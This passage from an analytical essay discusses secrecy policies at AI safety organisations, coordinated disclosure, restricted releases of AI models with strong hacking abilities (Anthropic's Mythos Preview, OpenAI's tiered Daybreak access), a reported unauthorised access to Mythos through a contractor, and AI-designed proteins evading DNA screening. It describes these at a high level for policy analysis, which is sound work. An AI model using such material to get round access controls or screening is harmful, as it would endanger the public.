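| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another alignment organisation | Every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outside researchers |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and the company assumes it cannot take the information back |

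Under Conjecture's policy, employees may tell colleagues that they work on a secret project, but nothing else about it. If a project member wants to let someone in, the other members can object, and the coordinator settles any dispute. The coordinator can also veto a newcomer whom everyone else has accepted. When Conjecture wrote the policy, the coordinator was its chief executive, Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior executive, loses their job, but the company promised to be lenient about mistakes.

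Conjecture justified keeping secrets from its own staff with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it drops to 21 per cent. The 99 per cent figure matches the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.002 per person per year, over five years.

Dividing people into separate projects limits what each person can give away, though it doesn't make anyone less likely to talk. Suppose the 30 employees work on six secret projects, five to a project, and that anyone who leaks reveals everything they know. If all 30 know everything, there is a 26 per cent chance of losing all six secrets, and the average loss is about 1.6 secrets. If each employee knows only one project, the average loss falls to about 0.3. The coordinator, who knows all six secrets, could still reveal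 them all in one careless evening.

Conjecture recognised that 99 per cent of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because people share them, but its policy makes any project that could conceivably advance capabilities secret by default. Anyone may ask for a project to start as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. In one of the policy's examples, an employee is chatting over coffee with a researcher from elsewhere, who mentions an idea related to the employee's secret project. The employee may listen but may not discuss the project, even if the two never meet again. This protects the secret, but the employee may miss a chance to learn from the researcher why the idea doesn't work.

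Conjecture also understood that secrecy is hard on people. Most of its employees were young immigrants who socialised largely with colleagues, and colleagues mostly talked about their projects. Since a lonely or stressed person is more likely to leak, the company considered giving people some open work alongside their secret work, and bringing a trusted friend into a project but telling them only its outline. It said that holding a secret should bring no status, and that a junior engineer might well know things a senior one didn't. It also warned employees not to brag to romantic interests.

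Under the policy, people are supposed to discuss secrets aloud and avoid writing them down where possible. This leaves less for a thief to find, but it works against good judgement because there are fewer records for checking later whether a decision was sound.

### What became of Conjecture's policy

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series of posts by anonymous members of the AI safety and effective altruism communities, examined the company in 2023. It described the policy as fairly ordinary and similar to how hedge funds and classified research projects divide up information. The critics' main worry was that because only Leahy could see everything, his staff might be unable to judge the company's strategy or tell whether their own work was adding to the risk from AI. The critics were unsure how serious this was in practice.

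The critics also had trouble assessing Conjecture's new research plan to build AI that imitates human thinking within limits, because the company was withholding the details under its infohazard policy. They suggested that Conjecture publish more technical detail unless it had concrete hazards in mind, in which case it could show the plan to a few trusted researchers.

Readers can accept the anonymous critics' point about Leahy without trusting them, because it follows from the rules Conjecture published. Some of their other accusations are harder to weigh because the critics relied partly on confidential sources. People who criticise secrecy can in this way end up asking for the same kind of trust as those who keep secrets. The critics acknowledged that their use of confidential sources made it difficult for Conjecture to answer.

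Conjecture had hoped that others would copy or improve on its policy. Many people praised it, but *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that, according to Conjecture, no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026. Leahy stopped leading the company that year. The policy had named co-founder Gabriel Alfour as next in line to be coordinator, so it at least allowed for the loss of the one person who knew everything.

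### How secrecy misleads the people who practise it

Beren Millidge proposed four conditions for calling something an infohazard, based on the effects of secrecy he had seen on alignment researchers. Most infohazard claims would not meet them. He says people can go wrong through a series of reasonable steps.

Suppose a researcher has an idea that she thinks could make AI much more capable. She keeps it to herself, so nobody can tell her that it is old or wrong. She doesn't search the literature thoroughly, because that is tedious and she has already decided not to pursue the idea. She doesn't test it either, because that would be capabilities research. She now has an idea that seems dangerous and no evidence against it. After ten such ideas, she may conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to find and that she is good at finding them.

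Even a literature search can mislead her. Journals rarely publish negative results, so several doctoral students may have tried and abandoned a simple idea that appears in no paper. To find that out, she would have to ask someone who works in the area.

Colleagues have little reason to correct someone who overstates the danger of an idea she is keeping secret. Her claim makes her appear both clever and responsible, and nobody can refute it without seeing the idea. Beren compares this to a market in which optimists can push up a share's price, but sceptics who think it overpriced cannot bet against it.

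A small calculation shows how much checking it might take to change this. Suppose that claiming to have a dangerous idea earns a person one unit of respect, that someone exposed as wrong loses three units instead, and that 95 per cent of such claims are wrong. If nobody checks, every claim earns one unit. If a reviewer examines a share c of the claims, the average gain is

1 − 3.8c,

because each exposure turns a gain of one into a loss of three. The gain disappears when c is about 0.26, so on these invented numbers the organisation would need to examine only about a quarter of its secret claims. It should be careful about what it punishes, though. If honest false alarms cost people respect, they will stop raising the alarm. It would be better to penalise people who claimed a danger without doing even a basic search.

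Secrecy can also protect people who abuse power. Beren describes organisations where access to secrets rises with rank and the senior people who benefit also decide what counts as dangerous. A leader can defend a bad decision by saying that the real reasons are too hazardous to share. A cynical leader can use the same excuse to isolate employees, so that they never discuss how he treats them, or to threaten a whistleblower with dismissal.

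Taylor's analysis of infohazards as conflicts helps explain why this is hard to stop. A person who is refused information usually can't check the reason for the refusal, because the reason depends on the information. A dishonest manager protecting himself can give the same answer as an honest one protecting the public, so employees who trust an honest manager can't tell when they should stop trusting him.

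Beren accepts secrecy in exceptional cases and assumes that most of these problems arise without bad intentions. He relies on what he has seen himself, and gives no counts and names no organisations, so it is hard to know how common the problems are. His sample may also be biased. People eventually told him their supposedly dangerous ideas, which is how he discovered that many were old, but people with really dangerous ideas may have been less willing to tell him.

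The botulinum case gives him some support, because the researchers' mistake came to light only once other laboratories had samples. MIRI is a more mixed case. It went from reporting steady progress to announcing failure within a year, so its researchers could notice that something was wrong, but they may have taken longer than outsiders would have.

### Experiments on secrecy and curiosity

Psychologists have tested two parts of this account, though not in research groups. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) reported three experiments on how people judge foreign policy information. Participants gave more weight to information they believed was secret, and they thought information was of higher quality when it was presented as secret rather than public. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were supposedly based on secret information.

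The last result is the most worrying for an organisation whose leaders cite evidence they can't share. Much like the participants, its donors and junior staff know only that secret evidence exists. The result about quality matters more for people with access to the evidence, who can read a memo and still overrate it because it is labelled secret.

The experiments don't show that researchers would make the same mistake about a subject they know well. An expert in training methods has better ways of judging a proposal than its label. Inferring quality from secrecy can also be reasonable if an organisation hides only its best work. The inference fails when the organisation hides work by default, as MIRI and Conjecture chose to do for much of their research, because the label is then very weak evidence of quality.

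A laboratory could easily test whether its staff overrate secret proposals. It could mix a secret proposal with several ordinary ones, remove the labels, and ask a reviewer who already has access to such material to rank them. If the secret proposals regularly rank in the middle, the staff have been overrating them.

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) examines how curiosity can lead people to do things they expect to be unpleasant. In one experiment, 54 students waited in a room with ten trick pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. For some students, red stickers marked the five pens that gave shocks and green stickers marked the five harmless ones. These students clicked about three pens on average. The others saw only yellow stickers and knew that any pen might give a shock. They clicked about five on average, although they had nothing to gain except finding out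 which pens gave shocks.

A second experiment gave each person pens of all three kinds, and people again clicked more of the uncertain ones. In a third, people pressed buttons that played either a pleasant sound or an unpleasant one, such as fingernails on a chalkboard. Those with mostly unlabelled buttons pressed about 39 and felt worse afterwards than those with mostly labelled ones, who pressed about 28. In the last experiment, people satisfied their curiosity less often if they first had to predict how they would feel.

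Lau and colleagues (2020) found something similar with a different task in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger at the risk of electric shocks*. The more curious participants were about how a magic trick worked, the more willing they were to risk a shock to find out.

Clicking a pen is trivial, but a researcher who pries into a colleague's secret project could lose her job, so the experiments are poor evidence about how often employees will break a rule. They are better evidence that an unexplained secret attracts attention even when people expect to regret learning it. This supports Conjecture's advice to avoid hinting that a secret exists. The prediction experiment also suggests having people write down what they would do with a secret, and how it might harm them, before they ask to learn it.

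### Replies from people who favour secrecy

Beren thinks alignment needs many contributors because most sciences do. A defender of secrecy can reply that alignment may be more like an engineering project, in which a small team builds one system that works and doesn't need the rest of the field to understand it. MIRI made a related argument about theory in 2018, when Soares argued that small communities often produce the decisive clarifications, which spread quickly once someone can state them clearly.

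The engineering comparison is strongest when a team knows what it has to build and can tell whether it has succeeded. A firm can test whether a bridge carries its load without showing outsiders the drawings. Soares himself wrote in 2018 that MIRI could not yet name part of the alignment problem precisely. A team in that position can't rely on a test to expose its errors, so it depends more on critics. The case for a small closed team should therefore get stronger as the field learns how to test whether a system is aligned.

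Others point out that companies keep trade secrets all the time without losing touch with reality, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks people can't work under secrecy. But the comparison between Conjecture and hedge funds leaves out how a hedge fund learns that it is wrong. A fund with a bad secret strategy loses money, which its investors can see without knowing the strategy. A soft drink company with a bad secret recipe sells fewer drinks. An alignment group that never uses an idea because it believes the idea is dangerous gets no such signal. An AI company that uses a secret training method in its next model does get one, because it can see whether the model performs better.

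Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, makes a more radical case in *please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024). She argues that very little research helps only alignment, because a design for an aligned system is usually a few changes away from one for an unaligned system. Even research that helps people understand what goes on inside an AI model can help a company in the AI race move faster. She would use public forums to teach people to reason well, in the hope that some will decide not to build dangerous AI.

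If Leake is right about how companies would use the research, the risks Beren describes may be worth accepting, because publishing an idea could bring a dangerous system closer, while misjudging one wastes a few researchers' time. But her argument is about what to tell the public. A circle of trusted researchers could follow her advice and still go wrong in all the ways Beren describes, especially if its members chose each other because they agreed. They would need critics inside the circle and would sometimes have to accept their objections.

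### Warning signs and remedies

A group can look for habits that tend to produce poor judgement, since it can't see its own poor judgement directly. A member could notice the signs below without learning any new secrets.

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| People call ideas dangerous before anyone has searched the literature | Require a search within two weeks, and drop the label if nobody does one |
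| In a year, no secret idea has turned out to be old, wrong or harmless | Have a sceptical specialist examine a random quarter of them |
| Someone wins an argument by citing evidence that others may not see | Give the evidence no weight until a person both sides trust has examined it |
| Access to secrets follows rank | Write beside each name on the access list what work the person needs the secret for |
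| Only the chief executive can see everything | Give a second person full access, preferably a board member whom the chief executive can't dismiss |
| Staff wait weeks for permission to consult a colleague | Set a deadline of a few days, after which a deputy decides |
| A secret project ends and nobody can say what went wrong | Write a private account of the failure, and publish whatever part of it is safe |
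| Employees think the policy forbids them to report mistreatment | State that it never covers misconduct, and name someone with access who will hear complaints |
| Someone has worked only on secret projects for months and has stopped talking to colleagues | Give them some open work, and a colleague who knows enough to talk to |

Some of these remedies involve telling more people a secret, but at the invented leak rate each extra person adds only about 0.2 per cent a year to the risk of a leak. If the newcomer has spent years working on training methods, she has a fair chance of recognising the researcher's trick within an afternoon, and then the others can stop keeping it secret.

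The remedy for arguments from secret evidence also takes little effort, but leaders may resist it. Suppose the head of the researcher's organisation says he is cancelling her project because of a hazard he can't discuss. She needs someone who has no stake in the project, and whom the head can't punish, to read the evidence and tell her whether it supports the decision, without telling her what the hazard is. If the head refuses to show the evidence to anyone, she has good reason to doubt him.

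## Giving dangerous findings to the people who must defend against them

An outsider who checks the evidence behind a cancelled project only has to judge whether the danger is real. People who can reduce a danger by changing the code, the AI model, the screening software or the law need to know more. Often they are strangers to the people who found the weakness, so the trusted few who hold the secret can't deal with it alone, contrary to the assumption behind the infohazard doctrine.

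### Who needs to see the hazard

A programmer can't repair a flaw if nobody will show her where it is, and a company that screens DNA orders can't test its software without examples of what the software should catch. Secrecy among defenders can also deprive evaluators of information they need to judge a risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, admitting that it has a limited understanding of who might attempt a biological attack and what they can do. Anthropic blamed this partly on restricted access to information, some of which national security agencies hold.

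Few defenders need everything, though.

| Who | What they need | What they can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | The exact flaw and a way to reproduce it | A finished attack tool |
| Evaluators of AI models | A version of the model that doesn't refuse, and accounts of how real attackers work | The names of intelligence sources |
| DNA screening companies | Sequences their software should flag, and harmless ones it shouldn't | Laboratory instructions |
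| Public health bodies | Which kind of threat has become easier, and for whom | Transcripts of dangerous conversations |
| Regulators | Evidence of the risk, and of whether the developer has reduced it | Working examples of misuse |

The last column matters because people sometimes claim a defensive need that they don't have. Suppose a laboratory wants to identify animal viruses that could cause a pandemic, so that others can prepare vaccines. Designing a vaccine already takes very little time, and nobody can run a proper human trial against a virus that no human has caught. A list of these viruses would therefore save defenders little time, but it could save an attacker years. Before sharing a dangerous finding, its holder should ask the recipient what she plans to do with it and whether she could do the same with less detail.

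### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security has a standard practice, called coordinated disclosure, for reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it before anyone else learns of it. It has four steps.

1. **Private report.** The finder confirms that the flaw is real and privately sends the maintainers enough detail to reproduce it.
2. **Repair.** The maintainers judge how serious it is, write a fix, and check that the fix doesn't break anything else.
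3. **Deadline.** The finder tells the maintainers from the start when she will publish. The convention is 90 days after discovery or, if the fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix.
4. **Publication.** The finder releases the technical details, so that users can check their own systems and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

The periods come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes them as the industry's longstanding convention and says Anthropic's own policy follows them. The 45 days give users time to install the fix, because they remain exposed until they do. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to act, since a vendor who could keep a flaw secret forever might never repair it.

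Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) reported that some experts wanted other fields to copy this practice. They suggested that researchers with potentially harmful results could wait until a countermeasure was ready and publish both together. That works only if somebody can build a countermeasure, which is often harder outside software.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them

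The convention is based on the assumption that flaws are hard to find, so maintainers receive reports of them slowly. In early 2026 Anthropic began scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too useful to attackers for general release. By 22 May the company had found far more flaws than maintainers could repair.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
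|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The figures are not strictly subsets of the ones above them, because Anthropic sent some reports unchecked at the maintainers' request, including 175 of the 530. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts more broadly and lists 1,596 reported findings in 281 projects, with 97 confirmed repairs.

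Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of repairs: most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software were overloaded. They were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair.

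Suppose a finder sends twenty serious flaws to a project that can repair one every two weeks. By day 90 the project has repaired six, so a finder who kept to the 90-day deadline would publish fourteen flaws that still work. The project would finish the last repair after 40 weeks. If outsiders rediscover each flaw at an average rate of two a year, as assumed earlier for the software flaw, they would find about ten of the twenty before the project repairs them. If the project can repair one flaw a week instead, they would find about six before repair.

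Slowing the reports down, as the maintainers asked, doesn't make the flaws harder for others to find, and it leaves the finder with a growing list of unrepaired weaknesses in important software, which is itself a serious data hazard. Anthropic's 827 unreported flaws would be worth a great deal to a thief. A finder who has more flaws to report than a project can handle does better to send the worst first, attach a tested fix to each, and pay somebody to help the maintainers review them. She can start each flaw's 90-day period when the project has time to work on it, but she can't extend it for years. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and the rediscovery rate will rise when they do.

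Flaws get repaired faster when the people looking for them also own the code. Anthropic says that in three weeks people used one of its publicly available models to repair more than 2,100 flaws, largely because companies were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders in April 2026 under Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. About 50 organisations took part at first, mainly to search the software they built or maintained for vulnerabilities.

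In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, which were largely missing from the first group, so a hospital supplier had to wait about two months longer for access than a large bank.

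Most defenders had to wait even longer. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. The company said it couldn't give everyone access to the model because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

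The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought that restricting the Mythos model sounded necessary. But the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a fantastic public relations move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it strange that maintainers had repaired almost none of the dangerous flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

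Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers can still exploit, but it could have answered part of Schneier's complaint without releasing those details. For example, it could have let an outside auditor see the whole list of flaws and report how the company counted them.

The evidence that the model finds real flaws is reasonably good. Six independent security firms, and Anthropic in a small number of cases, assessed 1,752 of the model's serious findings. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real but rated only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Anthropic works with these firms and published the totals, so this outside check was not fully independent. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, which is stronger evidence because Mozilla maintains the software. Anthropic also claims that partners found more than ten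 thousand serious flaws in their own software, but it gives no comparable breakdown.

None of this proves that Mythos can do what other models cannot. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, but Anthropic says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. If Schneier is right that other models are as good, restricting Mythos delays attackers very little, and repairing the flaws quickly matters even more.

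The restriction failed at least once within weeks. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* says that Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside contractor's systems, and had detected no compromise of its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, someone who worked for a contractor got in and then let colleagues use the model. The group reportedly used it only for harmless tasks such as making simple websites, partly to avoid notice.

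The damage was probably small, but nobody had vetted this group to use Mythos. Although Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, the weak point was a supplier that was not one of them. A company estimating how many people can reach a restricted model should include its contractors' staff.

### OpenAI's tiers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI lets defenders apply for access, which it grants at different levels. It began a trusted access scheme for cybersecurity in February 2026, and by April TestingCatalog reported that the scheme was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The scheme later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products.

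OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI began releasing the model in September, only a small group of testers could use its full cybersecurity capabilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders couldn't check whether they included any water companies, for example.

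By late November 2026 OpenAI's help page described three levels of access to Astra.

| Level | Who can have it | How Astra treats cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Normal safeguards, unless the user belongs to an organisation with Red approval |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals |

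An independent researcher can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Blue approval gives her nothing extra with Astra, but it reduces refusals on some older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

How much defenders gain from greater access depends on their work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI wrote and ran the test, and completing a request doesn't mean that a defender needed it. Still, based on these figures, Blue seems meant for everyday tasks like reviewing code, and people who study how attacks work probably need Red.

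Applicants for either level must explain what they will use it for, pass identity checks, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell or share their access. The reduced refusals are off by default.

These terms let OpenAI close an account and examine what its owner did, whereas a confidentiality agreement can't make someone unlearn a secret. This matters more as more people are given access. If ten thousand members improperly shared their access at the invented leak rate of 0.002 per person a year, there would be about twenty incidents a year. That many leaks would expose any secret, but a company that notices misuse quickly can still limit the harm from each incident.

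The programme's repairs are harder to establish. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits worked across 19 projects with OpenAI. Mozilla also repaired a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5 two days before a hacking contest, and five of the six entries against Firefox were then withdrawn. If the repair was the reason, several teams had independently found the same flaw, so it wouldn't have stayed secret for long, but there may have been other reasons. OpenAI disclosed these results itself, but others could check Mozilla's repair and the contest's list of entries.

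In August OpenAI said it had found over 400 serious flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system and was still working with others to repair them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays two differing accounts from November of a later model's work on the Linux kernel. CyberScoop reported that the model had developed attacks for 948 vulnerabilities and that the software's owners had repaired them all. TechCrunch described 948 potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches, at a total cost of $1.2 million. The difference matters because a prepared patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users install it. If TechCrunch is right, each proposed repair cost about $1,270.

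Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face's staff had the same problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on their company. An independent researcher in that position may end up using the same unrestricted models as the attackers, with no company monitoring how they are used.

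### Repairing DNA screening in private

The biology case took much longer and involved fewer people. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI protein-design tools could produce versions of a toxin that the software wouldn't recognise. They created designs on computers and enlisted DNA suppliers to test them against the screening software, which missed them.

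Horvitz and Wittmann had written up the problem by October 2023. At a workshop that month, a White House biosecurity official read the paper and advised them not to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. They then had to recruit people to repair the software without making its failure public.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts how the group chose whom to tell. Jacob Beal, who worked for a company that makes screening software, asked who could safely know and how dangerous the information was. The group decided to include anyone with the skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since such people were already so close to the problem that, in Beal's words, there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

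This applies the idea of counterfactual rarity to people. Telling someone a secret adds little risk if she could work it out within hours. But having the skill to work it out doesn't show that she is trustworthy, and she might never have thought to look. The group would still have needed another reason to trust her.

Microsoft's security staff advised on how computer emergency response teams handle unrepaired flaws. The researchers and screening companies then developed updated software, and Microsoft says the fix went to DNA synthesis companies around the world. A preprint on the process came out in December 2024, about fourteen months after the first report, and the peer-reviewed paper by Wittmann and colleagues appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The findings stayed private before the preprint for nearly five times the 90 days that are usual in computer security.

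Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the repairs greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four of the repaired tools a harder test. Two performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but upgraded versions of both did better.

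The researchers scored each tool with Matthews' correlation coefficient, which counts both kinds of mistake. If a tool correctly flags TP hazardous sequences and misses FN, and correctly passes TN harmless ones and wrongly flags FP, its score is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect tool scores 1, and one that is always wrong scores −1. On inputs as difficult as those US guidance recommended that tools handle by October 2026, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. On a test with 100 hazardous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool would score 0.8 if it misclassified ten of each and 0.5 if it misclassified 25 of each. These counts only illustrate the scale, because the real test had about five times as many hazardous sequences as harmless ones.

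The test included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study. It therefore measures whether the tools still detect those sequences under harder conditions, but it can't show what share of all dangerous designs they would catch. Many of the researchers also worked for companies that sell DNA or screening software. An independent laboratory would be a better judge, but it would need the same hazardous test data.

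Wittmann and colleagues also cite a laboratory study using harmless proteins. It suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and evade the repaired screening. They warn that better tools could make this type of screening ineffective, so the repair may be temporary.

The researchers did not publish the 2026 study's detailed data because the data could help someone evade screening. People can request access from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. This lets other scientists check the work without putting the data online, and it spares the researchers from vetting strangers. However, one of the researchers, Tessa Alexanian, works for IBBIS, and the paper doesn't give criteria for access or a way to appeal, so a critic of the study might reasonably want someone else to handle their request.

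James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier that took part, said afterwards that the field needed "more formal norms" for deciding what is a significant information hazard. According to the National Academies, he also wanted a shared vocabulary so that people don't misunderstand each other. Colleagues can settle such questions informally, but a stranger whose request is refused needs to know which requirement she didn't meet.

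The repair also protects people only where suppliers use it. The think tank IFP estimates that roughly 80 per cent of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, and early in 2026 no American law required any of them to do so, Transformer reported. Diggans also supports having makers of DNA synthesis equipment screen their customers, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Regulators could not sensibly require the new software without knowing that the old version had failed, so publication was part of the defence.

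### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Speed | People admitted | Vetting | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Usually 90 days at most | A few maintainers for each flaw | Little, since they are responsible for the code | Everyone eventually sees the flaw and the fix |
| Project Glasswing | Partners found serious flaws within weeks | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Anthropic picks important software and checks security | Anthropic reports totals, and outside firms check some findings |
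| OpenAI Daybreak | Depends on approval | Thousands of professionals, but fewer at the Red level | Identity, purpose and ability to help defenders | OpenAI monitors members but doesn't name Astra's first testers |
| DNA screening study | About 14 months to a preprint | A small group of researchers and companies | The group's own judgement, and later IBBIS for data | Peer review, and a retest by mostly the same people |

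Coordinated disclosure is the easiest of these arrangements to trust because it involves the fewest people and ends with the most openness. It suits a single flaw that someone is known to be able to fix. When nobody knows where the flaws are, defenders have to search for them, and a search tool is useful to far more people than knowledge of any one flaw.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold defenders to stricter standards than they accept themselves. Daybreak applicants must prove their identity and explain their purpose, but OpenAI's help page mentions no appeal outside the company for those it rejects. Anthropic chooses its partners, counts their discoveries and decides when outsiders may see the details. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

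Companies could make their programmes more accountable without revealing any unrepaired flaws. Each could publish how many applicants it rejected, and from which industries, and how many flaws users had reported, repaired and installed fixes for. An outside body could hear appeals and review a random sample of the findings. If the sample showed that small hospitals were waiting months while large software companies got access in days, the company would know to admit small hospitals next.

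### An access plan for the software flaw

The company that found the flaw in the open-source program doesn't need a large access programme, because it knows who can repair the code. If the maintainers can have a tested fix ready in a week, the company could proceed as follows.

| Day | Who learns | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three maintainers | The exact flaw, a way to reproduce it and a draft fix |
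| 7 | Thirty engineers at ten organisations that run the program for many customers | The tested fix and the release date, but no working attack |
| 7 | The national cybersecurity agency | How serious the flaw is, how many servers it affects and the release date |
| 14 | Everyone | The fix, a warning to install it, and temporary protection for those who can't |
| 59 | Everyone | The full technical details |

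The company shouldn't announce before day 14 that it has found something serious, because the news alone could set others searching for it.

The second week delays the fix for everyone else, so it needs a justification. Suppose 10,000 servers run the program, and their owners take 20 days on average to install a fix. Attackers can study the fix as soon as it comes out, so an immediate public release would leave 200,000 server-days of exposure (a server-day is one server unprotected for one day). If the ten organisations run half the servers and install the fix on the release date, the exposure falls to 100,000 server-days.

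The extra week also adds risk. At the earlier rediscovery rate, there is about a 7 per cent chance that someone else will have found the flaw by day 14. Even if that person had found it by day 7 and attacked throughout the week, the delay would add only about 5,000 server-days on average. Telling thirty more people a week early adds about 0.1 per cent to the chance of a leak, at the usual invented rate. On these assumptions, the early warning is clearly worth giving.

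It would be much less attractive with a long list of recipients. If the company told 1,000 engineers, and people in this business leaked ten times as often as assumed, the chance of a leak during the week would be about 32 per cent. The company should therefore choose organisations by how many servers they can protect on the first day, and ask each to name the engineers who will do the work. Being a large customer isn't enough to justify a place on the list. On day 14, small organisations that aren't on the list should get a warning that a part-time administrator can follow.

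If someone is already attacking, however, the maintainers should release whatever protection they have at once, even if it means switching off part of the program, because each day they stay silent leaves all 10,000 servers exposed.

One person at the company should keep a dated list of everyone who received the details, and publish the timeline with the technical report. If a maintainer doesn't reply within three days, she should contact another, and then ask the national agency to make contact. If the problem still isn't fixed on day 90, she should tell users how to protect themselves but leave out the working attack. She can agree to a short extension if the maintainers show her a nearly finished fix and name a release date.

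## Deciding what an AI system may tell, and to whom

The company with the software flaw can keep a list of everyone who has the details, but the biology testers can't do the same, because anyone can get the knowledge that worries them by asking a public AI model.

The infohazard doctrine suits a secret that a few people hold. A public AI model learned most of its biology from papers, textbooks and web pages that anyone can read, so most of the individual facts would be available without it. But the model can gather facts from many sources, apply them to one person's problem and answer follow-up questions. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb raised the same worry about combining public facts, but it was a single article, whereas a model can write a new one for every user and its developer can't read them all in advance.

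The developer has to decide which questions the model should answer, and for whom. Refusing reduces harm only if the answer would have made someone more capable of causing it, so the developer should first find out whether it would.

### Do the answers make people more capable?

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer. For each task, participants had either access to several leading AI models or only the internet. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding problem each. The most complex tasks took up to 13 hours.

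Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times the original level. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5 per cent the odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent.

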